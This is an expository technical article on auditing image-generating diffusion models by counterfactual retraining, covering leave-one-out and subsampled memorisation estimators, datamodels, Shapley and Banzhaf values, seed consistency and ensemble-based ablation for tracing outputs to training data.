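# Counterfactual retraining as an audit of image generators: tracing memorised and harmful outputs to training data

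## What does it mean to say that a training image caused a generated image?

Counterfactual retraining is a method for finding out how an AI image generator's output depends on its training images. An investigator removes some of those images, retrains the generator without them, and compares the new version's output with the original's. The method matters most when there are too many training images for anyone to look through. An artist may suspect that a generator has copied a painting, a private person may recognise their own face in an output, and a regulator may want to know which training data contributed to a harmful picture. All of them are making, or want to make, a causal claim about training data, and an investigator must decide what that claim means before testing it.

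### Training and sampling

Most image generators today are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the standard recipe. Take a training image $x_0$, pick a random noise level $t$ between 1 and 1,000, and mix the image with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, a separate random number for every pixel value:

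$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows, so $x_1$ is nearly the clean picture and $x_{1000}$ is nearly pure static. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, receives the noisy picture and the noise level and outputs an estimate of the noise. The training loss is its average squared error:

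$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\; t\right)\right\|^2\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over noise levels, training images and draws of noise. Training changes $\theta$ in many small steps, each lowering the loss on a handful of images. As Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, a training image influences training only through the gradient of the loss on that image, which determines the direction in which the image pushes the parameters. The finished network therefore contains no file of pictures, only parameters that all the images have shaped together.

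Generation runs in the opposite direction. It starts from pure noise $x_T$ (with $T = 1000$) and repeats one update until $t$ reaches 1:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z_t$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the per-step factor whose running product is $\bar\alpha_t$. The bracket subtracts a portion of the estimated noise. The last term adds a little fresh noise $z_t$, scaled by $\sigma_t$, at every step except the final one. Some other samplers add no fresh noise, so the starting noise is their only source of randomness.

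To make the picture follow a text prompt, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, turned the prompt into vectors and fed these into the denoising network. The loss has the same form as before, with the prompt as an extra input. They also ran the whole process on a compressed version of the image, which a separate network then decodes into pixels. This design, called latent diffusion, is the basis of Stable Diffusion, and it requires much less computation for both training and generation.

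### Removing a training unit

Once training is over, four things fix a generated image: the training data, the randomness of the training run, the prompt, and the noise that goes into sampling. The counterfactual question changes the first and holds the prompt and the sampling noise still. Write $D$ for the training set, $s$ for the part to remove, $p$ for the prompt, $\eta$ for all the sampling noise and $G$ for the sampling procedure. The comparison is then between

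$$y = G(\theta_D;\, p, \eta) \qquad\text{and}\qquad y_{-s} = G(\theta_{D\setminus s};\, p, \eta)$$

where $\theta_{D\setminus s}$ are the parameters that come out of training on everything except $s$. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, call $y$ the factual sample and $y_{-s}$ the counterfactual sample. The removed part $s$ is a training unit. It can be a single image, all the images of one person, or all the works of one artist, and in principle any way of dividing up the training set will do. Training a new model from scratch on everything except one unit is leave-one-out retraining.

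A causal claim can be about one training image or a group of them, and the test must remove whichever the claim is about. If a photographer complains about one photograph, the model should be retrained without that photograph. Testing an illustrator's complaint that a generator imitates their style requires removing everything they drew from the training data. A positive result from that test would not show that any single drawing mattered.

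The reasoning follows counterfactual theories of causation in philosophy, which explain "c caused e" through the conditional "If c had not occurred, e would not have occurred", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. The best-known version is the one David Lewis published in *Causation* (1973). Lewis later revised it because of preemption, where a backup cause would have produced the same effect if the actual cause had been absent. Similar pictures in a training set may be backups of this kind, so removing one might not stop the model from generating the image.

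Under the strict definition, the test is whether $y$ and $y_{-s}$ are identical. This is too strict for real networks, because training starts from random parameter values and uses the images in random order. Dai and Gifford therefore measure how far apart the two samples are.

### Resemblance, dependence and reproduction

People who say that a generator "copied" a picture may mean that an output resembles the picture, that the output depended on it, or that the model can reproduce it. Anyone who has both images can check resemblance without using the model. Dependence is the counterfactual relation just defined, and it concerns one particular output. A model can reproduce a picture if some combination of prompt and noise would make it generate a near-copy, even if no one has tried that combination.

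Imagine a generator that has learned from many thousands of paintings, among them one of a lake.

- One output shows a lake with much the same composition. Remove the painting, retrain, and the same lake comes back, because plenty of other lake scenes remain. No prompt brings out the painting itself. There is resemblance and nothing else.
- Another output shows a street at night and looks nothing like the painting, but after retraining without the painting the sky over the street has a different colour. This output depended on a picture that it does not resemble and that the model still cannot reproduce.
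- Now suppose that typing the painting's title does produce a near-copy. A portrait made with some other prompt can still be unlike the lake and stay the same when the painting goes. The model can reproduce the painting, and yet the portrait neither resembles it nor depends on it.

Dai and Gifford show that a generated image does not always depend on the training picture it most resembles. For each of two outputs, they found the training picture at the smallest pixel distance, then removed its artist's works by ablation, which means switching off the parts of a specially built generator that had learned from them. With a model trained on 1,336 artworks, the closest picture was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Without Campin's works, the model generated a significantly different image. With a model trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest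 was *View of Castel Gandolfo* by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones, and removing all of Jones's works left the output largely unchanged. Finding the closest picture does not establish dependence, since every output has one, however distant.

Pixel distance can also be misleading when an image is shifted by just a few pixels, as van den Burg and Williams (2021) note in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*. Better similarity measures deal with that problem, but they still don't show whether the generated image depended on the training image.

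### What an auditor can compare

Two models, one trained with a given unit of data and one without, differ in millions of parameters that nobody can interpret directly, so an auditor has to compare something the models produce or compute.

One test compares the images that the original model and the model retrained without the unit generate from the same prompt and noise, using a measure of the distance between them. This shows whether a particular output would have looked different without the unit, which is the natural question when someone asks where a specific picture came from. The answer depends somewhat on the distance measure. Dai and Gifford used pixel distance and also the distance between the images' representations in OpenCLIP, a network that captures what a picture shows, because pixel distance alone can mislead. Even if the image changes a lot, the retrained model may still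 be able to make the original picture from different noise.

**The loss or likelihood of a given image.** Here the auditor generates nothing. They take an existing image, usually the disputed training image, and ask how probable it is under each model. Van den Burg and Williams define a leave-one-out memorisation score for training image $x_i$:

$$M_i = \log P(x_i \mid D) - \log P(x_i \mid D\setminus\{x_i\})$$

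where $P$ is an average over repeated training runs. A score of zero means that including the image made no difference to its own probability. A score of 10 means that including it made it $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely. This quantity is one form of counterfactual memorisation, and it answers the question of how much the model's fit to an image comes from having trained on that very image.

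Van den Burg and Williams worked with variational autoencoders (VAEs), an older type of generator that turns short random codes into pictures. One handwritten digit in their data had a log probability of about −178 when they left it out of training, which made it an extreme outlier. Including it in the training data, with no other change, raised that to about −97, roughly average for pictures of that digit. This happened even though there was no gap between the loss on training images and on test images, which people sometimes take as a sign that nothing has gone wrong.

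They also tested whether the memorisation score tracked resemblance, using a VAE trained on photographs of celebrities. For each training photograph, they calculated the ratio between its distance to the nearest generated picture and its distance to the nearest real photograph outside the training set. They found no strong correlation between this ratio and the memorisation score. The result covers only one type of generator, and not a diffusion model, but it is direct evidence that a nearest-neighbour search can miss memorisation that removing the photograph from the training set would reveal.

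Exact likelihoods are hard to work with in diffusion models, so Georgiev and colleagues use the denoising loss instead. They add noise to the image, have the network estimate the noise, and average the squared error over about 20 draws. A lower loss goes with a higher likelihood. This method takes little compute, and it can detect the effect of training on a picture even if the generator would almost never produce that picture. For the same reason, it cannot show that training on the picture influenced any actual output.

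An auditor can measure how often a kind of output appears by generating many images from each model and counting those with some feature, such as a certain person's face, an artist's style or prohibited content. Comparing the counts shows whether the unit of training data made such outputs more common. This is usually the right question about harmful material, where the concern is broader than any single output. Georgiev and colleagues made a similar count within one model. They stopped a generation partway, completed it many times over, and used a classifier to find what share of the completions showed a horse. The same method can compare two models, and it does not require matching noise.

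This requires enough samples to find the output in question. Dai and Gifford report that researchers who extracted training images from large commercial-scale models found near-copies in around one in a million outputs, so an auditor who samples at random would expect one near-copy per million images. Estimating how often a model generates horses would take far fewer samples.

The measures can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose an auditor removes an artist's works and retrains the model, and the image generated from one particular noise sample changes from a woodcut to a photograph. Another noise sample may now produce the woodcut, leaving the overall rate of woodcuts unchanged. In that case, the artist's works affected the first output but not how often the model produces woodcuts.

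### Seed consistency

Comparing images from the same noise only makes sense if retraining on the same data would give roughly the same image, which is not true of many generators. Two older types, VAEs and generative adversarial networks (GANs), also turn random numbers into pictures, but Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) explain in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* that the space of those numbers can rotate freely between training runs. A retrained model may therefore produce the same range of pictures but assign a different one to each random input. Leave-one-out retraining would then change every output whichever image the auditor removed, so every training image would look like a cause.

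Separately trained diffusion models, by contrast, turn the same noise into similar images, a property Georgiev and colleagues call seed consistency. They trained many diffusion models independently on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and sampled from them with the same random seed, the number that determines the noise. The resulting images were very similar and often impossible to tell apart by eye. The pixel distance between images from two models was also far smaller with matching noise than with different noise.

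For a large system that follows prompts, they compared several published checkpoints (saved versions) of Stable Diffusion. Images made with the same seed again had much more in common than images made with independent seeds. This second result is weaker evidence for an audit, which retrains a model from new random parameters. The checkpoints belong to the first version of Stable Diffusion, whose later checkpoints continue the training of earlier ones, so some of the agreement may come from shared parameters.

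*The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared seven diffusion models of different designs, all trained on CIFAR-10. Each model generated images from the same 10,000 noise inputs. For each pair of models, the study counted how often their images from the same input scored above 0.6 on a similarity measure built for detecting copies. Even the least similar pair of models passed that threshold for 70% of the inputs. Models that generate by class also produced similar images when given the same class and noise. Such similarity was rare among GANs and VAEs.

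Wang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to simple statistics. A formula that uses only the average training image and how pixel values vary together predicts much of what a trained network will make from given noise. Removing one picture from tens of thousands barely changes those statistics, so most of the path from noise to image should stay the same. To test this explanation, they split a dataset into two parts with different means or variances. Models trained on these parts agreed much less than models trained on ordinary random splits, which often agree even when they have no training images in common.

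Two runs use the same noise only if they share both the starting noise and any fresh noise the sampler adds at each step. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, tested the two separately, using face generators and a sampler with 250 steps. Images from two runs had an average cosine similarity (where 1 means the same up to brightness scale) of 0.91 when the runs shared the fresh noise and 0.02 when they did not. The starting noise hardly mattered. With the fresh noise shared, similarity was 0.93 for the same starting noise and 0.89 for different starting noise. An auditor who saved only the starting noise from a sampler of this type would get an unrelated picture after retraining, and might attribute the change to the removed training data.

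Samplers that add no fresh noise avoid this problem, but ordinary software can still break the match. If one random-number generator serves a whole batch of images, the noise for each image depends on every earlier draw, so restarting a failed job changes the noise for every image that follows. *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (2026) describes a simple remedy, which is to give each prompt its own seed.

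Seed consistency is only a tendency. In the least similar pair of models that Zhang and colleagues tested, three in ten noise inputs gave images whose similarity fell below the threshold, even though the models had the same training data. Those models differed in design, so retraining with an unchanged recipe should give more consistent images, but some variation will remain. An auditor can measure it by retraining on the full data and generating again from the same prompt and noise. The distance between the new image and the original is the noise floor, and a counterfactual sample is evidence of dependence only if it lies further from the original than that. One run gives only one estimate of the noise floor, and another may give a higher one.

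## How is one image's effect estimated from models trained on random subsets?

To separate one disputed image's effect from retraining noise, an auditor can train a few dozen models with the image and a few dozen without it, then compare the averages. When nobody knows which image to suspect, every image needs a score, and repeating this process for each one takes a lot of compute. The usual remedy is to train each model on a random subset of the data and use every model to score every image. Researchers developed this method for classifiers, networks that label images, and later adapted it to generators.

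### Feldman's definition and its direct cost

The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proposed the underlying definition of memorisation in 2019. For a training image $x_i$ with label $c_i$ in a training set $D$, it is

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr_{h\sim A(D)}[h(x_i)=c_i] - \Pr_{h\sim A(D\setminus\{x_i\})}[h(x_i)=c_i]$$

Here $A$ is the training procedure and $h$ is a classifier it produces. The probabilities are over the randomness of training. Suppose 98% of classifiers trained on the full data label a blurry photograph of a bobsled correctly, but only 18% of those trained without that photograph do. The photograph's score is then 0.98 − 0.18 = 0.8. A typical photograph of a cat scores close to zero, because a classifier can learn to label it from other photographs of cats.

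Estimating the second probability requires models trained without $x_i$, and each image needs its own set. The standard error of a proportion is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so reducing it to $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ runs per image, or $n/\sigma^2$ for $n$ images. For 50,000 images and $\sigma = 0.1$, that is 5 million training runs.

### The subsampled estimator

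Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, removed the factor $n$ by sharing models between images. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw $t$ random subsets of the training set, each containing $m$ of the $n$ images.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. For a given image, separate the models that saw it from those that did not.
4. Subtract the average output of the models without the image from the average output of the models with it.

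Only the last two steps need repeating for each image, and neither involves training. The method works like a randomised medical trial. The models trained on the image are chosen at random, so the other images affect both groups equally on average.

The result is the average effect of adding the image to a random set of $m-1$ others, which can differ from the effect of removing it from the full training set. A larger $m$ brings the two effects closer but leaves fewer models trained without the image. Feldman and Zhang chose $m = 0.7n$.

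To illustrate the arithmetic, this invented example uses four training images, A to D, and eight generators trained on different subsets of them. The output is the percentage of each generator's pictures that show a lighthouse.

| Model | Training images | Lighthouses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 52 |
| 2 | B | 20 |
| 3 | C | 12 |
| 4 | D | 12 |
| 5 | A, B, C | 60 |
| 6 | A, B, D | 68 |
| 7 | A, C, D | 52 |
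| 8 | B, C, D | 28 |

Models 1, 5, 6 and 7 were trained on image A, and their average is (52 + 60 + 68 + 52)/4 = 58. The average of the other four is (20 + 12 + 12 + 28)/4 = 18, so the estimated effect of A is 40 percentage points. The same subtraction gives 44 − 32 = 12 for B, 38 − 38 = 0 for C and 40 − 36 = 4 for D. Comparing averages isolates A because each of the other images was used to train half of the models with A and half of those without it. Comparing a single pair of models would not isolate A, since no two of them differ by exactly one image.

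Random subsets are rarely so well balanced. If the models with D had happened to include A more often than the rest, D's score would have included part of A's 40 points. The usual standard error for a difference between two averages accounts for this chance imbalance, and it is about 5 points for A and 17 for D. With eight randomly drawn subsets, an auditor could be fairly confident about A's effect but could not tell D's 4 points from zero.

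### How many models are enough?

Feldman and Zhang proved a limit on the estimator's error. Write $\tau_i$ for the true average effect, $\hat\tau_i$ for the estimate, and $p$ for the smaller of $m/n$ and $1-m/n$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,(\hat\tau_i-\tau_i)^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{p(1-p)\,t}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-pt/16}$$

The first term shrinks as the two groups of models grow. The second accounts for the chance that one group has too few models. The formula includes the fraction of the training set used to train each model, but not the size of the full set.

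With $m = 0.7n$, $p$ is 0.3. For 2,000 models, the first term is $1/420$, or about 0.0024, and the second is negligible, so the standard error is at most $\sqrt{0.0024} \approx 0.05$. For 100 models, the sum is $0.0476 + 0.0767 = 0.1243$, so the bound rises to about 0.35. An error that large would make most scores between 0 and 1 useless.

The limit is pessimistic. A yes-or-no outcome has a variance of at most 1/4, and out of 2,000 models, about 1,400 are trained on a given image and 600 are not. The standard error should therefore be at most about $\sqrt{0.25/1400 + 0.25/600} \approx 0.024$, or 0.11 with 100 models. A hundred models are enough to detect a very strong effect on a yes-or-no output, but not a moderate one.

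In 2020, Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 classifiers on subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 on each of two smaller datasets. About 32% of the ImageNet training images had memorisation estimates of 0.3 or more. Removing all of these lowered accuracy on test images by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. The images with the highest estimates were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled.

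The same models can also be used to estimate how a training image affects the label predicted for a different image. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised ImageNet training image raised the chance of a correct label for a test image by an estimated 0.15 or more. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, 1,298 of which had only one such training image. To test repeatability, they ran the search twice on the smaller CIFAR-100 dataset, with 2,000 models each time. The two searches found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each list also appeared in the other. Even with thousands of models, a pair near the threshold may be listed by chance.

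All of these models were classifiers, so a high score means that a network learned a picture's label from that picture alone, which is no evidence that a generator could reproduce the picture.

### Datamodels

Subtraction treats the images one at a time. A datamodel handles them together, as a formula that predicts a model's output from the list of images in its training set $S$:

$$\hat f(S) = w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[x_i \in S]$$

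The indicator $\mathbf{1}[x_i \in S]$ is 1 if the image was in the training set and 0 if not. Linear regression finds the weights that best fit the outputs of the trained models. For the lighthouse table it gives $10 + 40A + 12B + 0C + 4D$, which is within 2 points of every model's output. The weights equal the differences calculated above because the table is balanced. The formula also predicts outputs for untried subsets, such as 66% lighthouses after training on all four images and 26% after training on B and D alone.

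Another advantage of regression is that it accounts for A while estimating D's effect. The standard error of D's weight is about 2 points, compared with 17 for plain subtraction with random subsets. But ordinary regression needs more models than images, unless we assume that most images have no effect.

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 small classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For each test image, they fitted a linear regression that used the presence or absence of each training image to predict the classifier's margin, which is how far its score for the correct label exceeds its highest score for a wrong one. A penalty in the regression set weak weights to zero. The predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margins of newly trained models. For about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200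 training images chosen for that test image made classifiers get it wrong.

*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) shows what the formula's weights mean when each image enters a subset independently with the same probability and there are enough models to make sampling error disappear. Without the penalty, each weight then equals the average effect of adding that image, which is also what subtraction estimates. The remaining prediction error comes entirely from interactions, where the effect of one image depends on which others are present.

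Datamodels predict a single number, so applying them to diffusion models requires choosing a number to represent the generated picture. Georgiev and colleagues took a partly denoised picture and measured how likely the model was to produce the final images that could still come from it. They did this separately for each denoising step, because a training image can push the picture towards its final form early on and away from it later. To test a set of attribution scores, they trained models on new random subsets and compared each model's measured output with the sum of the scores of the images in its subset. The rank correlation between these outputs and sums is the linear datamodeling score. A score of 1 means that the sums rank the models correctly, even if the sizes of the predicted effects are wrong.

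### Subset size and the Shapley value

When images interact, their estimated effects depend on how much of the data each model is trained on. Suppose a generator produces a certain picture only if three particular training images are all present. Removing any one of them from the full set changes the output from 1 (picture produced) to 0 (not produced), so each has a leave-one-out effect of 1. In random subsets that include each image with probability $q$, adding one of the three makes a difference only if the other two are also present, which happens with probability $q^2$. The estimated effect is therefore 0.81 at $q = 0.9$, 0.49 at $q = 0.7$ and 0.25 at $q = 0.5$.

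One way to avoid choosing a subset size is to average over all of them. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, does this with equal weight for every size:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}^{-1}\sum_{\substack{S\subseteq D\setminus\{x_i\}\\|S|=k}}\left[f(S\cup\{x_i\})-f(S)\right]$$

In the example, each of the three images has a Shapley value of 1/3. The values add up to the whole output, which makes them attractive for dividing credit or payment. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* that the average effect equals the Shapley value if every subset has its own inclusion probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This matches the example, since the average of $q^2$ over that range is 1/3.

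Feldman and Zhang suggested that their estimate is close to the Shapley value when each model sees half the data. The quantity it estimates in that case is usually called the Banzhaf value, which gives every subset equal weight, whatever its size. Most subsets of a large collection contain roughly half of it, so medium-sized training sets dominate the average. In the three-image example, the Banzhaf value is 1/4. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) shows that plain subtraction works for this value and that no way of drawing subsets makes it work for the Shapley value. Lin and colleagues instead use regression, and use the subset's inclusion probability to rescale the numbers that mark each image as present or absent.

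The Banzhaf value is also much less sensitive to training noise. Wang and Jia scored CIFAR-10 images by their effect on a classifier's accuracy, then repeated the scoring with different training randomness. The average rank correlation between repetitions was about 0.001 for leave-one-out scores, 0.04 for Shapley values and 0.86 for Banzhaf values.

Stable estimates are a poor reason to choose half-size subsets if the claim is about the full training set. Lin and colleagues planted poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10 to make classifiers mislabel a test image. Discarding up to half of the data at random did not weaken the error, so removing any one picture from the full set would have had almost no effect. Individual pictures began to matter only in training sets between 10% and 50% of the original size. A high score from small subsets shows that an image can matter when data are scarce, but estimating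 the effect of removing it from the real training set requires subsets close to full size. Even then, a duplicated image may get a low score, because models trained without one copy have usually been trained on another.

### From labels to likelihoods

A generator has no correct label to count, which is why the memorisation score of van den Burg and Williams compares log probabilities. To estimate it, they replaced random subsets with a K-fold scheme. It splits the training set at random into $K$ equal parts and trains $K$ models, each of which misses one part. It then repeats this with $L$ fresh splits. If $p_{\ell,k}(x_i)$ is the probability that the model missing part $k$ of split $\ell$ gives to image $x_i$, the memorisation score is

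$$M_i = \log\left[\frac{1}{L(K-1)}\sum_{(\ell,k)\,\text{with}\,x_i} p_{\ell,k}(x_i)\right] - \log\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{(\ell,k)\,\text{without}\,x_i} p_{\ell,k}(x_i)\right]$$

They set both $K$ and $L$ to 10, so they trained 100 models. Each image was in the training data of 90 models and missing from the other 10. Random subsets of 90% of the data would give the same split on average, but some images would be missing from only a few models.

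The scores for CIFAR-10 ran from about −180 to about 900, with a median of 97. A score of 97 means that including an image in the training set made it about $10^{42}$ times as likely, which is a factor of about 1.03 for each of the image's 3,072 colour values if the change is spread evenly over them. Van den Burg and Williams warn that such scores are not necessarily comparable between datasets.

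The CIFAR-10 pictures with the highest memorisation scores included both strange and ordinary-looking ones. The finished model's probabilities would not have identified every highly memorised picture either. Among celebrity faces, more than half of the 5% most memorised pictures had log probabilities in the central 90% of the range when they were in the training data. All of these generators were VAEs, so the results are weak evidence about diffusion models.

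The formula can be unreliable when models disagree strongly, because it averages probabilities before taking the logarithm. The model that gives an image the highest probability can then outweigh all the others. If one model's log probability is −100 and another's is −110, the second adds almost nothing to the average. Nine times as many models are trained with the image as without it, so the group trained with it is more likely to include an unusually high value. An image with no real effect could therefore get a positive score.

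In October 2026, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, defined counterfactual memorisation for diffusion sampling by averaging the logarithms themselves:

$$m(x_i,D)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\left[\log p_\theta(x_i)-\log p_{\theta'}(x_i)\right]$$

The parameters $\theta$ come from training on all of $D$, and $\theta'$ from training on everything except $x_i$. The probability density of the final sampled images is $p_\theta$. The denoising loss is only a proxy for $\log p_\theta$, and the gap between them depends on the model and the image, so subtracting one model's loss from the other's may not cancel it.

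Retraining without each image in turn required too much computation, so Sule and colleagues removed the ten most memorised pictures together, from training sets of 128 and 1,024 ImageNet images. They then compared the denoising loss on each of the ten with and without the group, assuming that the gap stayed within limits. The model trained on the pictures quickly reached a lower loss on them. The gap levelled off, then grew again as nearly all of that model's outputs became copies. This leave-group-out retraining measures the defined quantity only indirectly, and the result for one picture may partly reflect the absence of the other nine. The paper mainly proposes a detector that needs less computation and is based on the curvature of the loss.

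### Why the error limit does not carry over

The figure of 0.05 for 2,000 models depends on outputs that are either 0 or 1. Feldman and Zhang's proof relies on such outputs having a variance of at most 1/4. When one group contains no models, the proof uses 1/2 as a safe guess. Lin and colleagues likewise assume outputs between 0 and 1, as do Wang and Jia.

For an output with a range of width $R$, the limit on the standard error is $R$ times as large. If an image's log probability could vary by 1,000 between models, 0.05 would become 50. A squared-error loss has no fixed maximum, so there is no general limit at all. The auditor has to estimate the error from the models themselves:

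$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{with}}^2}{t_{\text{with}}}+\frac{s_{\text{without}}^2}{t_{\text{without}}}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the output within each group and $t$ is the number of models in it. Suppose the log probability has a standard deviation of 30 in both groups. With each model trained on 70% of the data, 100 models would give a standard error of about 6.5, and 2,000 would give about 1.5. That could be precise enough to detect an effect of 97. But a few failed training runs can distort both the averages and the estimated error, especially in the smaller group.

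Distances between images have a maximum if pixel values are bounded. For a CIFAR-10 image with values between 0 and 1, the largest possible pixel distance is $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55. Dividing every distance by 55 makes the error limit valid again, but an error of 0.05 on the new scale is about 2.8 on the old one, which may be larger than the image's effect.

Average distances can also hide an image's effect. Suppose an auditor measures how far each model's output lies from the factual sample. Models trained with a certain image might make the sky greener, and models trained without it might make the sky redder by the same amount. Both groups would then have the same average distance, so the estimated effect would be zero even though the image determined the colour of the sky.

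An auditor can restore a yes-or-no output by setting a threshold in advance, for instance by checking whether the picture made from a fixed prompt and fixed noise is a near-copy of the disputed image. The original error limit then applies, but the audit won't detect any change that doesn't cross the threshold.

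## How can an ensemble forget an image without being retrained?

Zheng Dai and David Gifford, computer scientists at MIT, combine models that were each trained on only part of the data into one working generator. The subsampled estimator uses such models only for measurement, and the disputed output comes from a different generator. In the combined generator, an investigator can remove an image's influence by switching off every component that trained on it. The remaining components then generate the counterfactual sample without new training.

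Dai and Gifford called this design an encoded ensemble in *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023). They extended it to people and artists in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), and they call it a diffusion ensemble in their 2026 study.

### Codewords

Each training unit gets a unique codeword, a string of $n$ zeros and ones, where $n$ is the number of components. Every codeword has the same number of ones, $h$, called its weight. Component $i$ trains on exactly the units whose codewords have a 1 in position $i$, so a unit with the codeword 1100 goes only to components 1 and 2. If half of each codeword is ones, each component trains on about half of the data. All the images in a unit share its codeword, so the method works the same way whether the unit is one photograph or an artist's whole output.

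The components are complete diffusion models, trained separately. During generation they all receive the same noisy picture and estimate its noise, and the ensemble uses the average:

$$\hat\epsilon(x_t,t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_{\theta_i}(x_t,t)$$

This happens at every denoising step, so the components work together on one picture. To ablate a unit $s$, the investigator averages only the components with a 0 in its codeword $c(s)$:

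$$\hat\epsilon_{-s}(x_t,t)=\frac{1}{n-h}\sum_{i:\,c_i(s)=0}\epsilon_{\theta_i}(x_t,t)$$

Running the sampler again with the same prompt and noise gives the counterfactual sample.

None of the remaining components was trained on the unit, so the removal is exact, provided that no other part of the generator was trained on it either. Several of the ensembles used latent diffusion with Stable Diffusion's pretrained image-compression network. Dai and Gifford note that this network's training data may overlap with the ensembles'. For some of their face generators, they trained a new compression network on a separate set of photographs.

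### Why no other unit disappears

Ablating unit $s$ leaves at least one component that trained on any other unit $s'$. The two units have different codewords, each with exactly $h$ ones, so the codeword of $s'$ has a 1 in some position where the codeword of $s$ has a 0. The component at that position trained on $s'$ but not on $s$, so ablating $s$ doesn't remove it.

The number of available codewords is $\binom{n}{h}$, the number of ways to choose $h$ positions out of $n$. It is largest when $h$ is half of $n$. Four components then provide 6 codewords, and 22 components provide

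$$\binom{22}{11}=705{,}432.$$

For large $n$, this number is close to $2^n/\sqrt{\pi n/2}$, so each extra component nearly doubles the number of units the ensemble can handle. The number of components needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of units. Thirty-three would be enough for a billion units, whereas leave-one-out retraining would take a billion models. Mixing codewords of different weights would not help because, by Sperner's theorem (1928), no larger collection of codewords can guarantee that removing one unit never removes another.

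### What ablation does to the other units

The smallest useful example has four components and six units.

| Unit | Codeword | Components trained on it | Components left after ablating A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 1, 2 | none |
| B | 1010 | 1, 3 | 3 |
| C | 1001 | 1, 4 | 4 |
| D | 0110 | 2, 3 | 3 |
| E | 0101 | 2, 4 | 4 |
| F | 0011 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |

At first, every unit is in half of the components. Ablating A leaves components 3 and 4. Unit F is now in both remaining components, while B, C, D and E are each still in half of them. If the generated picture changes, the cause could be the absence of A, the greater weight of F, or the loss of two of the four components.

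A single model retrained on B to F would give all five units the same weight. So would an ensemble rebuilt without A from the same codewords, because it would still have four components, with each unit in two of them. The ablated ensemble matches neither of these retrained versions. This follows directly from Dai and Gifford's construction, although they do not work through the case. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that ablation leaves a smaller ensemble than retraining would.

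In a larger ensemble, the weights of most units shift less. Ablating one unit from a 22-component ensemble leaves 11 components, and a typical other unit is in five or six of those. But the weights of a few units still shift a lot. With 50,000 units and random codewords, simple counting suggests that about nine units would be in only one of the remaining components and another nine or so would be in ten of them.

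Keeping the remaining units equally represented, whichever one is removed, would take far more components. Dai and Gifford proved in 2023 that an ensemble needs at least as many components as units to achieve this balance. This was practical in their small test, which had seven classes of handwritten digits and seven components. Each class was in three components, and each pair of classes shared exactly one. Ablating a class therefore left four components, with every other class in two of them.

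Ablating a generated picture's own class changed the picture's class 93% of the time, and ablating a different class still changed it 43% of the time. Dai and Gifford could not tell how much of that 43% came from the real influence of other digits and how much from shrinking the ensemble. Unequal weights cannot explain the 43%, because the remaining classes were balanced.

Removing components should matter less in bigger ensembles. When a 16-component digit generator was built up one component at a time, using the same noise throughout, each addition generally changed the picture less than the one before. Occasionally the picture switched back and forth between two forms.

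They also compared the method with an ideal ensemble that has a component for every possible subset of the training data. Dropping every component that saw a given unit leaves exactly the ideal ensemble for the remaining data, so there is no reweighting problem. For $N$ units with random half-weight codewords, the expected prediction of the ablated ensemble differs from this ideal by at most

$$\ln(16)\,N^2\,C\,\binom{n}{n/2}^{-1}$$

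where $C$ is the largest value a component can predict. For 50,000 units and 22 components, this comes to about 9,800$C$. That is no guarantee at all, since two predictions between $-C$ and $C$ can never differ by more than 2$C$. With 40 components the limit would fall to about 0.05$C$. Even then it would apply to the average over many random assignments of codewords, and any one ensemble could be further off.

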